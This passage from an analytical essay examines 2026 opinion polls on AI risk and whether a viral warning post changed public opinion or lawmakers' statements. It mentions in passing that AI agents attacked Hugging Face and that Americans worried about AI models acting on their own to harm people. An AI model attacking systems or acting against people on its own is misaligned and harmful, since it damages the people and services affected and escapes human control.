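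Other YouGov polls suggest that worry is rising. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for *The Economist* on September 18–21, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The rise in concern reported in its title may well be real, but it had started earlier. In August 2025, 36% of Americans thought AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits and 25% thought the opposite, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones. The question wording differed between these two polls, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but both were taken well before the post.

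Different pollsters have asked about the pace of AI development, so their results can be roughly compared. The share of Americans who said it was too fast was almost the same in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's October poll. YouGov's May figure was seven points higher than AP-NORC's October figure, but the two polls used different types of sample and different answer options, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a real fall in concern.

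CBS News also polled Americans in both periods. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults on May 13–15 and found that a majority expected AI to take away jobs, as in the previous year. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. Worry about jobs appears in both polls, but worry about AI acting on its own was in the headline only in September. Opinion may have changed, or pollsters may have started asking about it.

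Pollsters followed the news. Two days after the post, YouGov asked Britons whether they considered extinction by AI realistic, in *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* then asked where the British public stood after a week of warnings. The results of new questions prompted by dramatic news are often widely reported, and readers may mistake a first measurement for a rise in concern.

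In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) used the Politico poll to describe a frightened country. The poll found that 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, but this included 26% who chose "moderate", which doesn't amount to terror. Another 20% called the risk significant, and 17% thought human extinction almost certain. The "now" in the title also implies a change that a single poll can't show.

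Politico's result on policy needs similar care. In its poll, 48% agreed that AI is advanced enough to justify a pause. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option, more people chose it than chose a halt. People who want AI development slowed will accept a pause if a pollster offers nothing milder.

Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to Coxon's post. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, opposition to data centres grew, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, over a thousand AI workers signed the July letter, and OpenAI announced that its newest model was artificial general intelligence. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the post, before several of the September polls came out. A pollster could have isolated the post's effect by interviewing a new random sample every day from late August. Asking people whether they had heard of Coxon would help less, because those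 who had would be people who already follow AI.

### Whether the post moved opinion or politicians

The evidence suggests that the post did not transform public opinion. The one close comparison shows no change in general pessimism about AI, and most of the measured growth in concern came earlier. By May, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good had risen eight points, and Semafor reported that nearly half of adults under 30 held that view. A smaller effect on fear of extinction is quite possible. In experiments, reading a few headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's estimates of that risk, and a week of national coverage is more exposure than that. However, nobody seems to have published the before-and-after figures that would show such an effect.

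The post drew attention to a concern people already had. In 2023, when few politicians would say "extinction", more than four in ten liberals and conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity. The evidence for this concern comes from polls, not from the post's view count. If the post had got 1 million views, as Sharma's did, 73% of Americans might still have given Quinnipiac the same answer.

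The change among politicians is easier to date, because they mentioned the danger within a day of the post. Axios claimed that the post had stirred "countless" members of Congress to call for new rules, but it named only five, one of them a Republican. Most of the five had already taken a position. Lieu had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Sanders had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before. Cruz had more to lose by agreeing, but Lichtenberg quotes him calling the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

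In the remarks quoted in these reports, no member of Congress mentions what voters think. Beyer hoped the warnings would persuade his colleagues, and Axios published the researchers' statements partly so that members of Congress would see them. Lawmakers seem to have treated the post as testimony from people who know the technology, much as Ursula von der Leyen treated the 2023 statement. Treating it that way isn't a misreading of public opinion, although the 169 million views surely made lawmakers feel safer speaking.

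Data centres may have influenced politicians' response to the post more than ordinary readers'. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that electricity bills and possible job losses had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections. Senators with angry constituents therefore already had a reason to criticise AI companies before Coxon's post, and a warning about extinction gave them a grander way to do it. As a result, representatives could end up talking about superintelligence to voters who wanted cheaper electricity.

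The post also doesn't appear to have made AI the most important issue for most voters. On election day, eight weeks later, most named the economy or the state of democracy.
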